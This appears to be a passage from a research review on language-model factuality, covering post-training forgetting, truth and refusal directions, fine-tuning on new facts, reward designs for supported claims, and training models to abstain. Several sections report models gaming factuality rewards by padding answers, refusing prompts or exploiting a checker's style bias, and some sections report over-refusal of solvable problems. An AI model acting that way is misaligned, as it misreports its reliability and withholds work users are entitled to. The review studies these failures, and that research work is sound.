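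|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88% | 59% | 58% | 0.085 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 72% | 37% | 32% | 0.085 |
| Mistral Nemo | 71% | 63% | 66% | 0.016 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 72% | 64% | 64% | 0.000 |

The prompt therefore explains little of the gap in the Gemma 3 models. But Gemma 2 showed no loss on the full test, so instruction tuning doesn't always cause one.

Khalil and Mourad conclude that the tuned Gemma 3 27B had forgotten facts. In 8 to 12 samples per question, the base model gave the correct area at least once for 95% of the questions, but the tuned model did so for only 69%. The same drop could also occur if the tuned model still stored the facts but couldn't produce them. Instruction-tuned models also tend to repeat the same answer across samples, which gives the right answer fewer chances to appear.

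The result also comes from only four pairs of models, all with fewer than 32 billion parameters, and six kinds of fact. The largest losses were on exact numbers. The best wording for each model was chosen using the same 100 questions that were scored, which makes the percentages in the table a little too high.

In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) looked for losses more broadly, using 12 multiple-choice tests and almost 30 combinations of model and training. A model that forgets ten answers and gains ten others has the same average score as before, so they compared answers item by item and subtracted the changes they would expect from guessing. Instruction tuning caused low to moderate losses, which were usually smaller in larger models, and substantial gains in mathematics.

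Losses were highest in the categories labelled culture and knowledge, but these labels are loose. The culture category consists of tasks on sports and film recommendations, and the knowledge category includes counting objects. Harmon and colleagues caution that after a loss the model may still have the fact but no longer produce it, and that a gain may reflect better use of knowledge the model already had. In some of the specialised models they tested, apparent losses came from answers in the wrong format.

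### Truth directions and other internal comparisons

Looking inside the models is another way to separate stored knowledge from expressed knowledge. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares the internals of base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

They first located where each model used a fact. They ran a model on a true statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and on a false one with a different city. They then copied the internal activity at one layer and word from the true run into the false run, and measured how far this moved the model's output from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". They repeated this for every layer and word to map how much each affected the output. The maps for the base and instruction-tuned Llama models correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven sets of statements.

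Activity copied from the base model almost always worked in the post-trained model, but copying in the other direction often failed. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training keeps the base model's representations of facts and also adds new ones. The maps show where a model processes facts but not how many it retains, so they are consistent with the losses in Gemma 3.

They also compared the models' "truth directions". A network's internal activity at one point is a list of thousands of numbers, which can be treated as a position in space. A truth direction is the difference between two averages:

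truth direction = average activity on true statements − average activity on false statements

There are two main tests of such a direction. The first uses it to classify statements on other subjects as true or false. The second, called steering, adds the direction to the model's activity while it judges a false statement, or subtracts it for a true one, to see whether the verdict changes. A steering score of 1 means that the verdict moved as far as it could, and 0 means no change. These are the results for the instruction-tuned Llama model, using its own truth direction and the base model's:

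| Statements | Classification, own direction | Classification, base direction | Steering, own direction | Steering, base direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 94.7% | 95.9% | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Inventors | 88.7% | 92.2% | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Various facts | 82.5% | 80.9% | 0.62 | 0.66 |

The base model's direction worked about as well as the tuned model's, so post-training seems to have left this part of the model largely unchanged. But the direction may not represent truth in general. Du and colleagues measured the activity just before the model wrote "TRUE" or "FALSE", so the direction may partly represent the word the model was about to write. The statements were also simple and uncontroversial, so a direction that tracked common belief would have passed both tests.

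Post-training changed the models' refusals far more. Researchers can compute a refusal direction in the same way, from harmful and harmless requests. Removing the tuned Llama model's refusal direction cut its refusal rate on harmful requests from 98% to 1%, but removing the direction computed from the base model lowered it only to 95%. To study confidence, Du and colleagues examined "entropy neurons", which make a model's probabilities more or less spread out without changing their order. These neurons were much the same before and after post-training, so they don't explain why assistants are overconfident.

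### Recognising a fact and producing it

A model can also recognise a correct answer that it can't produce. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight open models 150 invented facts, such as the cure for an invented disease, using ten differently worded sentences for each fact. During training, they asked the models to name the cure, confirm a correct one and reject a wrong one.

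All the models learned to recognise the facts before they could produce them. Recognition is easier, since guessing gets half of yes-or-no questions right, but models often scored well above half while producing almost none of the answers. When Davidson and colleagues then trained the models on unrelated facts, production fell sharply, while recognition declined more slowly and levelled off higher. The tuned Gemma 3 models may therefore still recognise, in yes-or-no questions, some of the areas they failed to produce.

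Updating a fact also affected the two abilities differently. Davidson and colleagues replaced the old answer with a new one in every training sentence and continued training. The models switched to producing the new answer, but when asked about each answer separately, they accepted both. The new sentences did not mark the old answer as wrong, and real news often doesn't either. Testing only whether a model produces the new answer would not reveal that it still accepts the old one.

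They found a similar gap between recognizing and producing correct answers in large commercial models. GPT-5.4 gave the correct score for 50% of basketball games from around 2013, accepted the correct score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. If the model judges a correct score and a wrong score for the same game separately, and the two judgements are independent, it would accept only the correct one in 70% of cases (0.80 × 0.88) and only the wrong one in 2.4% (0.20 × 0.12). Otherwise, it would accept both or neither. Asking the model to check proposed answers can thus be more reliable than asking for the answer.

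### Fine-tuning on facts that are new to the model

Supervised fine-tuning data often includes facts that the base model doesn't know. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the effect on one model, a version of Google's PaLM 2. They sorted questions by whether the model could already answer them, then fine-tuned it on mixtures with different shares of known and unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. As it learned the unknown facts, it hallucinated more, roughly in proportion to the number it had learned. Stopping training early or removing the unknown facts from the data limited this increase.

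Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models. They tested each question 20 times with different examples in the prompt. A fact counted as known if the model was consistently right, and unknown if it was never right. They then fine-tuned on 8,000 facts of each kind and tested the model on other known facts that were not in the training data. These are the results for the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters:

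| Training | New facts learned | Known facts in the training data | Other known facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known facts only | Not applicable | 99.9% | 95.8% |
| Known and new facts | 94.6% | 99.0% | 78.0% |
| Known and new facts, changing only the attention layers | 1.0% | 94.6% | 93.1% |

Fine-tuning added knowledge here, since the model learned nearly all the new facts. But accuracy on the other known facts rose to 93% as the model learned the question format, then fell by about 15 percentage points. It didn't fall when the training data contained only known facts, so the new facts caused the drop. Training only the attention layers prevented most of the drop because the model learned the format but almost none of the new facts.

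Kaplan and colleagues trained a model on invented places, each assigned to a country. After a million of these new facts, the model's accuracy on real places fell by 39 points when the invented places had realistic names, such as Bergadena (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and by no more than 4 when they had random codes. A popular explanation is that training a model to answer questions beyond its knowledge teaches it to guess. That doesn't explain the difference, because both kinds of place train the model to state facts it had no way of knowing, so both should teach guessing.

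They conclude that new facts interfere with old ones about similar names. In their simplified model of memory, learning a new fact changes the scores of possible answers to an old question:

change in an answer's score = learning rate × push towards that answer × overlap between the two names

The overlap measures how similar the model's internal representations of the two names are. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also raises the score of "Greece" for Milan, because the model represents both names as cities. If many such changes lift "Greece" above "Italy", the model gives the wrong country for Milan. A random code overlaps less with Milan, so learning a fact about one does less harm.

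This explains errors on facts that a model used to know, which is how Kaplan and colleagues define hallucination. Guessing may still explain errors on questions the model could never answer. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites an earlier finding that a fine-tuned model's answers to unfamiliar questions resemble the responses in its training examples about unfamiliar facts. If those responses admit ignorance, the model could learn to say that it doesn't know instead of guessing.

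Kaplan and colleagues also found a way to teach new facts with less damage, called self-distillation. They first trained the model on known facts and froze a copy of it. They then added the new facts and trained with

loss = cross-entropy loss + divergence from the frozen copy's probabilities

The second term penalises changes in the model's predictions, much like the penalty in RLHF. Accuracy on the other known facts fell by only about 2 points, and the model learned almost as many new facts as before. Penalising changes in the weights was much less effective.

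Self-distillation also helped with ordinary instruction data, in which facts are incidental. A base model answered 82.0% of held-out factual questions correctly. Its accuracy fell to 79.5% after ordinary fine-tuning on 15,000 examples but rose to 85.2% with self-distillation. Changing only the attention layers gave 86.0%, although this version followed instructions slightly less well than the others. Attention-only training had taught almost no new facts in the main experiment, so its gain here probably came from better use of facts the model already had.

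### What fine-tuning can do for factual accuracy

Fine-tuning probably helps most when a base model has stored a fact but doesn't state it in reply to an ordinary question. In that case, the training examples should cover many ways of asking and mostly use facts the model already knows. To check whether fine-tuning made any answers worse, a developer can ask the assistant a set of questions, give the base model the same questions as unfinished sentences, and compare individual answers as well as average accuracy.

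Fine-tuning can also add a limited set of facts, preferably with a safeguard such as self-distillation. It is poorly suited to facts that change often, which are safer to look up. Each update may damage the model's recall of similar facts, and the model may still confirm the old answer.

Better recall doesn't make a model prefer the truth. Jang and colleagues' model learned from examples with the wrong capitals how to respond to new kinds of prompt, so the same kind of training could just as easily help a model state a myth it had learned from the web. A model will learn to favour the true claim over the myth only if its training examples or rewards depend on which one is true.

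## What happens when training rewards claims that evidence supports?

Rewarding a model for claims that evidence supports makes its long answers more accurate. In several experiments, the share of false or unsupported claims fell by about 40%. Most of the improvement comes from the model leaving out doubtful claims, so developers also have to keep its answers informative.

The method uses an automatic fact-checker instead of a human rater, because training needs scores for thousands of responses and checking them by hand is slow. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) cites a finding that professionals needed about nine minutes to check one machine-written biography.

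### How a long answer gets a score

Most later work follows the procedure that Tian and colleagues set out:

1. The model writes several responses to the same prompt, such as ten short biographies of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma.
2. A second model splits each response into separate claims, such as "Yo-Yo Ma was born in 1951".
3. A checker scores every claim. One kind of checker looks for support in a reference text, here the person's Wikipedia article. Another relies on the model's own consistency. It turns the claim into a question, has the model answer 20 times, and takes the share of answers in the largest group as the score.
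4. The response's score is the average over its claims.
5. For preference training, the higher-scoring response in each pair is the preferred one, so ten responses give up to 45 pairs. For reinforcement learning, the score is the reward.

The consistency check needs no documents, but it measures only the model's confidence. A myth that the model always repeats gets a perfect score. The check can also give a high score to a claim that contradicts the model's usual answer. If a biography contains the claim that Ma plays the flute, but the model answers "the cello" 19 times out of 20, the claim still scores 0.95.

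### Ten claims, two of them unsupported

Suppose an answer makes ten claims and the checker finds support for eight. A proportional reward is the share of claims with support, so this answer gets 0.8. An all-or-nothing reward is 1 if every claim has support and 0 otherwise, so this answer gets 0.

| Answer | Proportional reward | All-or-nothing reward |
|---|---|---|
| Eight supported claims, two unsupported | 0.80 | 0 |
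| The same, without one of the unsupported claims | 0.89 | 0 |
| The same, without either unsupported claim | 1 | 1 |
| The original ten, plus ten true but irrelevant claims | 0.90 | 0 |
| One supported claim | 1 | 1 |

The proportional reward gives credit for fixing one error at a time, but a model can also raise it by padding, which doesn't help with the all-or-nothing reward. Under both rewards, an answer with eight claims, all supported, gets the same score as an answer with only one claim that is supported.

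The all-or-nothing reward also favours short answers more strongly than the proportional reward does. If each claim independently has a 90% chance of being right, the all-or-nothing reward averages 0.9 for a one-claim answer and only 0.35 for a ten-claim answer. The proportional reward averages 0.9 for both, though it still favours dropping any claim that is less certain than the rest.

### Preference pairs and unfamiliar facts

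Tian and colleagues used DPO to train 7-billion-parameter Llama models on prompts about 296 well-known people and 150 medical conditions. Compared with Llama 2's chat version, which had ordinary RLHF, the error rate on people and conditions outside the training set was 58% lower for biographies and 40% lower for medical questions. With Wikipedia as the reference, the training also raised the number of correct statements.

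In these pairs, the model itself writes both responses, which matters a great deal. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried to improve Llama 2 7B with more accurate biographies that the same model had written using retrieved documents.

| Model | Claims supported | Errors per biography |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.1% | 22.0 |
| Base model with retrieved documents | 55.4% | 15.9 |
| Fine-tuned on its own biographies | 37.9% | 21.8 |
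| Fine-tuned on biographies written with documents | 35.7% | 23.7 |
| DPO on its own biographies, ranked by accuracy | 41.6% | 20.7 |
| DPO preferring biographies written with documents to its own | 23.5% | 34.9 |

Training on the better examples made the model worse, and much worse with DPO. Lin, Gao and colleagues suggest that the documents contained facts the model didn't know, so training taught it to produce unfamiliar details even when it had no documents. This fits Gekhman and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning a model on facts it doesn't know increases hallucination.

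Ordinary alignment can do the same kind of harm, because its human-written answers may contain facts that are new to the model and its rewards usually favour longer, more detailed responses. *FLAME* therefore uses the model to identify which prompts call for facts. For those prompts, it uses the base model's own answers for supervised fine-tuning and adds DPO pairs ranked by factual accuracy. With Llama 2 70B, the share of supported claims in biographies was 5.6 points higher than after ordinary alignment. On general instructions, a judge preferred the model's responses to those of the ordinarily aligned model 51.2% of the time, so the change did not make them worse.

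A model trained on a preferred answer can also learn the errors in it, so *Mask-DPO* (2025) trains only on the correct sentences in the preferred answer and the incorrect ones in the rejected answer. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) uses simple factuality labels to correct pairs in which people preferred the less factual answer.

### Rewarding precision, detail and relevance

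Preference pairs usually come from one round of responses, written before training begins. In online reinforcement learning, the model keeps writing new responses as it changes, and training favours those that score above the average for the same prompt. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, applied this to long answers with the following reward:

reward = supported claims ÷ (all claims + 1) + λ × log(1 + supported claims) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's, otherwise 0)

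The three terms stand for precision, detail and relevance. The 1 added in the first term prevents division by zero, but it also lowers the scores of very short answers. If every claim is supported, an answer with one claim scores 0.50 on that term and an answer with eight scores 0.89.

They trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 7,000 machine-written prompts, using 3,000 for supervised fine-tuning and 4,000 for reinforcement learning. A larger Llama model checked each claim against Google Search results. The table shows averages over six sets of test prompts.

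| Training | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |

The paper's main model was trained with rewards for precision and relevance but not for detail. Its unsupported claims fell from 22.1 to 10.8 per answer, and its answers still became more detailed.

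The model trained for precision and detail did best on both counts of claims, but the judge rated its answers lowest. It had padded them with true but mostly irrelevant statements. In an early experiment, when a model was asked who Leon Wildes is, it replied that he is an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

### The binary retrieval-based reward

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) used an all-or-nothing reward instead. The researchers took prompts from real conversations with chatbots and saved up to ten web pages for each. During training, the model Qwen3 32B compared each whole response with the most relevant passages of those pages. The reward was 0 if it found a contradiction and 1 if it didn't.

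This reward is more lenient than the all-or-nothing reward in the example above because it penalises unsupported claims only when a saved page contradicts them. A model can therefore invent details about a person whom the pages barely mention. Requiring support would penalise those inventions, but also true claims that the pages omit.

These are the results for Qwen3 8B. The long answers are biographies and descriptions of other real people, places and things.

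| Training | Unsupported claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval (quality of responses) | Average of ten general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| DPO | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 | 61.2 |
| Reward for general quality | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| Proportional reward | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| Binary reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 | 62.2 |

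The average biography shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. Nearly all of the roughly 16 claims that the model dropped per biography were wrong. The training taught the model to make fewer claims that it was likely to get wrong, and evidently didn't add knowledge. On short questions, the model avoided wrong answers largely by saying that it didn't know.

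The binary reward reduced the model's other abilities only slightly, though Chen, Asai and colleagues had a rule to stop training if any general score fell by more than 10%. When they made the penalty for moving away from the starting model too weak, the model earned its reward with very short, uninformative answers. Their comparison is probably a little unfair to the proportional reward, because they seem to have used it without the relevance term that prevented a similar loss of quality for Chen, Kulikov and colleagues.

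### Deciding which claims to keep

If the gains come from leaving out doubtful claims, a model could learn to do that directly. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, call their version calibration-aware generation. It relies on supervised fine-tuning:

1. A model reasons about a question and answers it.
2. A checker compares the claims in each reasoning step with search results and labels the step reliable or unreliable.
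3. GPT-5 rewrites the answer so that it depends only on the reliable steps, without adding information.
4. The model learns to produce the reasoning, the labels and the shortened answer.

A step counts as reliable if the share of its claims with support reaches a threshold. In theory the best threshold depends on how bad an error is:

threshold = cost of a false claim ÷ (cost of a false claim + value of a true claim)

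If a false claim does as much harm as a true claim does good, the model should include any claim with at least a 50% chance of being right. If a false claim does nine times as much harm, the model should require a 90% chance. Thresholds of 40% to 50% gave the best scores in tests, but they would be too low for medical advice.

They trained on 5,000 questions from an online forum and also reran training with the two reinforcement learning rewards described above. In the next table, recall is the number of supported claims as a percentage of the number typical for such a prompt, capped at 100%.

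| Training | Qwen3 8B: claims supported | Qwen3 8B: recall | Llama 3.1 8B: claims supported | Llama 3.1 8B: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.2% | 79.4% | 62.9% | 67.7% |
| Precision, detail and relevance | 60.3% | 78.0% | 63.0% | 80.6% |
| Binary reward | 62.7% | 76.2% | 62.6% | 81.0% |
| Calibration-aware generation | 70.8% | 73.1% | 70.4% | 79.0% |

Calibration-aware generation improved precision by 7 to 11 points. The Qwen models' answers became 56% to 63% shorter, and those from the 8-billion-parameter model lost some correct content.

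In the reruns, neither reward made much difference to precision, although both had produced large gains in the original papers. This suggests that the gains depend heavily on the set-up. The reruns don't refute the original results, though, because the prompts and checkers differed, and researchers tend to tune their own method more carefully than its rivals.

### Rewarding coverage as well

An answer can make many supported claims and still leave out what the user needed. *From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives each question a rubric, a list of required and optional points that a good answer should cover. Two commercial models draft each rubric and a third merges the drafts. The coverage score is 0.8 times the share of required points covered, plus up to 0.2 for optional points if the answer covers all the required ones. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement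 Learning* (2025) similarly prepares a factual checklist in advance and combines it with rewards for readability and format and a penalty for length.

The best-balanced reward in *From Refuse to Richness* was

reward = 0.5 × (1 if no claim lacks support, otherwise 0) + 0.4 × coverage + 0.1 × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's, otherwise 0)

Without the last term, an error-free answer scores 0.56 if it covers one of five required points and 0.82 if it covers all five. A model therefore scores higher by adding important content it is sure of. The training data consisted of 4,000 prompts, half of which included a document to answer from.

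| Model and reward | Answers with every claim supported | Coverage | Claims per answer | Creative writing wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, no training | 21.4% | 45.9% | 16.0 | 20.8% |
| Support only | 41.2% | 33.4% | 11.7 | 10.8% |
| Coverage only | 9.7% | 54.6% | 36.0 | 37.6% |
| Combined | 27.3% | 49.9% | 24.9 | 29.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B, no training | 20.6% | 36.4% | 19.4 | 4.6% |
| Support only | 51.2% | 16.3% | 8.6 | 1.6% |
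| Coverage only | 14.9% | 52.8% | 34.5 | 5.6% |
| Combined | 38.2% | 46.1% | 17.8 | 5.8% |

Rewarding only support roughly doubled the share of error-free answers, but it reduced coverage and made the models worse at creative writing, where support doesn't matter. The combined reward improved every measure for Qwen, but support improved less than half as much as when it was rewarded alone.

Qwen's remaining gain came mainly from prompts that included a document. On one such test, the share of error-free answers rose from about 44% to 58%. When the model had to write biographies from memory, that share fell from about 10% to zero. A rubric can make a model attempt the important points, but it can't supply facts the model doesn't know.

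### How models exploit the reward, and how to tell

Training can make a model's answers more accurate but less informative. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3 4B with an all-or-nothing reward, and the share of biographies without an error rose from 5.0% to 44.2%. But claims per biography fell from 16.6 to 8.0, and the model refused about 30% of the prompts. The scoring counted refusals as correct, so they may explain most of the rise. The reward deducted at most 0.2 for thin answers, so a thin answer without errors still received at least 0.8, while a detailed answer with one error received nothing. To detect lost content, researchers can report refusals, supported claims per answer and coverage separately from the share of claims with support.

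Mistakes by the checker distort the reward too. Suppose an answer makes 20 claims, all true, and the checker wrongly rejects 2% of true claims. A proportional reward falls by 2% on average, but an all-or-nothing reward falls to zero about a third of the time. The same 2025 paper found that checking every claim in a model's reasoning made its answers worse on one test, possibly because the checker treated tentative steps as final claims. People can find such errors directly by checking a sample of the verdicts. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues did no human validation because of the cost, which they put at about $4 per response. At that price, a sample of 200 responses would cost about $800.

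With enough training, a model may also learn to produce whatever the checker scores highly. When Chen, Asai and colleagues had their checker rate factuality from 0 to 10 instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict, the model exploited the checker's bias towards certain styles. A separate checker can reveal this, because the training reward will keep rising while that checker's score doesn't. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues therefore used different models to check claims in training and in the final test. But both checkers searched Google, so the test couldn't reveal errors in the web pages.

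### Whose facts does the model learn to state?

A checker can only compare a claim with the evidence supplied for it, so the choice of evidence determines which sources the trained model's claims will match.

| Work | Evidence behind the reward |
|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues | Wikipedia, or the model's own repeated answers |
| Chen, Kulikov and colleagues | Google Search results |
| Chen, Asai and colleagues | Up to ten saved web pages per prompt, found through Google |
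| Luo, Peng and colleagues | Search engine results |
| *Enhancing Reliability* | Web texts, and search results supplied with a trivia collection |
| *From Refuse to Richness* | Supplied documents, or the judge's own knowledge where there is none |

Suppose that 80% of the pretraining text about a question repeats a myth and the Wikipedia article refutes it. A reward based on Wikipedia would train the model towards the truth, which pretraining could not do. But if the saved web pages repeat the myth, a true answer gets 0 because it contradicts them, and the myth gets 1. The reward would then make the model more likely to repeat the myth than it was after pretraining.

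The search method and the checker's instructions affect how likely this is. Chen, Asai and colleagues searched with a chatbot's answer from the original conversation, so a mistaken answer could lead to pages that share the mistake. Their binary checker treats the search results as the factual baseline, but they tell their claim-by-claim checker to consider whether a site is trustworthy and to call a claim inconclusive if the evidence conflicts.

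Using a model's own knowledge as evidence has a similar weakness. In *Beyond Math and Code*, Fan, Hao and colleagues (2026) point out that the judge and the model being trained may have learned from similar text and so have the same gaps. They instead count how often a sentence's subject and object appear near each other in Wikipedia. They checked 700 sentences by hand and found that 24% were correct when the subject and object never appeared together, compared with 81% when they appeared together at least 20 times.

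The count is quick to compute, and training with it took between a fifth and a tenth as long as with four other factuality rewards. But it doesn't reflect what the sentence says about the pair, so "Einstein failed mathematics" and "Einstein excelled at mathematics" would get the same score. Fan and colleagues therefore also reward answers that match a known correct one. Accuracy rose for all six models on all five sets of questions, by an average of 9.6 points on TruthfulQA, though some of that gain presumably comes from the known answers.

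Before training, developers can test a checker on pairs of true and false answers, as they can test a reward model. To test the checker's sources, they should choose questions on which popular websites contradict strong evidence. Repeating the test with different evidence, such as Wikipedia instead of search results, would show how much the checker's verdicts depend on the source.

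## Can training teach a model to say that it does not know?

Training can teach a model to say that it does not know. In one set of experiments, training with a reward that treats a wrong answer as worse than no answer cut wrong answers by more than half, while right answers fell by about four percentage points at most. It is harder to train a model to decline only the questions it would have got wrong.

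### When guessing pays

Suppose a right answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L. If the model has a chance p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − L × (1 − p)

This is better than the zero for abstaining only when

p > L ÷ (1 + L)

| Cost of a wrong answer (L) | Answer only if the chance of being right exceeds | Expected score for an answer with a 60% chance |
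|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

If a wrong answer scores the same as "I don't know", a model raises its expected score by guessing, even at a stranger's birthday. Kalai and colleagues point out that credit for abstaining works as well as a penalty for wrong answers. If a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0.75 and a wrong answer earns 0, the model scores best by answering only when it is more than 75% confident, the same threshold as with a penalty of L = 3.

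A reward can teach a model to say that it does not know only if the model has a usable estimate of its chance of being right, and post-training often makes that estimate worse.

### Reinforcement learning with no penalty

The usual reward for training a model to reason is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else, so L is zero. We expect this to train the model not to abstain, and several experiments have found that it does.

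*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer outright. One asks how much medicine to give a dog, stating the prescription in milligrams per kilogram but not the dog's weight. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the instruction-tuned models they were built from. The drop also appeared in mathematics and science, where reasoning training had raised accuracy. The models often expressed doubt while reasoning but then gave a definite answer.

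They also tested Tülu 3 after each stage of its post-training. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO made it abstain more on most kinds of unanswerable question, and reinforcement learning on checkable answers then made it abstain less. A system prompt describing when to abstain helped both ordinary and reasoning models. All of these models date from early 2025 or earlier, so the effect may be larger or smaller in newer models.

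Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) found in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* that ordinary reinforcement learning could cut refusals of unanswerable questions by more than 80%. They then replaced 10% of the training problems with versions missing necessary information, and rewarded "I don't know" on those. With this change, Qwen2.5 7B refused 81% of unanswerable word problems and 94% of unanswerable factual questions, compared with 1% of each after ordinary training. Its accuracy on school mathematics fell from 90% to 88%. A model with 1.5 billion parameters learned much less, refusing only 4% of the unanswerable word problems and 35% of the unanswerable factual questions.

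This reward gives credit for "I don't know" only when the question has no answer. A model that is sure an answer exists should therefore still guess, however little it knows, as with an obscure person's birthday. The answerable questions in Shi and colleagues' tests were also all mathematical, so the tests can't rule out that the model had begun to refuse factual questions in general.

*Abstain-R1* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model whose reward also depended on correctly explaining what information was missing. The model couldn't earn the full reward with a bare refusal, which is less useful to the person asking.

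### TruthRL's three rewards

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses questions that do have answers. Its reward is +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, so L is 1 and the threshold is 50%.

Training favours responses that score above the average for a group of responses to the same question. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention 0, an abstention is above average exactly when the group has more wrong answers than right ones. In a group of eight with one right answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions, the average is −0.5, so training makes abstention more likely. With five right, one wrong and two abstentions, the average is +0.5, so abstention becomes less likely. Training can therefore encourage abstention on some questions and discourage it on others without anyone labelling which facts the model knows.

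Wei and colleagues trained two models on one set of questions, CRAG, and tested them on CRAG and three others, with and without retrieved documents. They compared the method with several alternatives:

- Ordinary supervised fine-tuning teaches the model the reference answers.
- R-Tuning samples 256 responses to each training question. If none is right, it replaces the reference answer with "I don't know" before supervised fine-tuning.
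- The two-way reward gives +1 for a right answer and −1 for everything else, including an abstention.

These are the averages for Llama 3.1 8B over the four sets of questions. The remaining responses were abstentions.

| Training | Right, no documents | Wrong, no documents | Right, with documents | Wrong, with documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompt only) | 32.1% | 53.1% | 37.7% | 54.1% |
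| Supervised fine-tuning | 24.8% | 75.2% | 41.1% | 58.9% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 40.1% | 48.8% |
| Two-way reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 52.2% | 47.7% |
| TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 44.4% | 18.8% |

The two-way reward produced the most right answers and almost no abstentions. Without documents, TruthRL had 5.7 points fewer right answers than the two-way reward and 42.8 points fewer wrong ones, so it avoided about seven wrong answers for each right one it lost. With documents, it avoided nearly four. On a set of CRAG questions that almost no method could answer, TruthRL abstained 84.5% of the time and was wrong the other 15.5%.

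Results for Qwen2.5 7B were similar, but the drop in right answers was more visible. Without documents, its wrong answers fell from 61.4% to 12.9% and its right answers from 22.7% to 18.6%.

Wei and colleagues also tried other rewards for abstaining and concluded that zero is best, but that conclusion depends on how they scored the models. The reward determines how likely an answer must be to be right before answering scores better than abstaining. This threshold is 25% for a reward of −0.5, 50% for zero and 75% for +0.5. Their main score, right answers minus wrong ones, also has a threshold of 50%, so it favours the model trained with a reward of zero. On CRAG with documents, that model scored 37.2 and the one trained with +0.5 scored 34.7. If each abstention also counts for half a point in the final score, the +0.5 model scores higher, at 51.6 to 49.2. The best reward therefore depends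 on how much harm a wrong answer does.

### Declining too much

A model can avoid errors by declining every question, and some training makes models decline most questions, including ones they could answer before. Wei and colleagues trained models on CRAG and tested them on school mathematics. The model trained with R-Tuning declined 91.3% of the problems and solved 2.4%, down from 83.0% before training. The model trained with TruthRL declined 2.7% and solved 84.6%. R-Tuning had presumably taught the model to say "I don't know" to questions that looked unlike the ones it had learned to answer.

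Reinforcement learning can fail in the same way. Bottman and Oblomkov (*Honesty Is a Race*, 2026) trained a small model that answered about 70% of school mathematics problems correctly when it attempted them. When attempts earned more reward on average than "I don't know", the model kept answering. When "I don't know" earned sufficiently more, the model ended up attempting at most a fifth of the problems, although it could have solved most of them. It seems to have learned which response earned more reward on average, rather than which problems it could solve.

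A model can also fail to learn to abstain because it never tries abstaining. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* that if every sampled response to a question is an answer, changing the threshold shifts all the rewards equally. Comparing those responses with each other then provides no information about whether abstaining would have been better.

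Terven and colleagues tested whether a model needs to make this decision itself. They told Qwen3 14B what threshold to use, trained four versions of it with reinforcement learning, and compared them with two ways of screening the original model's answers, a filter and a selector. For the filter, they asked the original model whether each answer was true and corrected the resulting probability using 500 questions with known answers. They trained the selector on 8,000 labelled examples to recognise right answers. The score below is for 100 questions, averaged over thresholds of 65% and 85%, and declining everything scores 0. The selector and the four versions were trained only on TriviaQA questions, so the NQ-Open results show how well they transfer.

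| Method | TriviaQA: answered | TriviaQA: wrong among answers | TriviaQA: score | NQ-Open: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 79.4% | 42.9% | −14.1 | −27.9 |
| Best reinforcement learning version | 27.6% | 22.1% | +0.9 | −2.3 |
| Filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | +2.4 | −3.1 |
| Selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | +4.2 | −1.2 |

Reinforcement learning did much better than the prompt but barely better than declining every question, and changes to its design made no consistent difference. The selector did best and took about a third as long to train as each reinforcement learning version. On NQ-Open, every method did worse than a program that always prints "I don't know".

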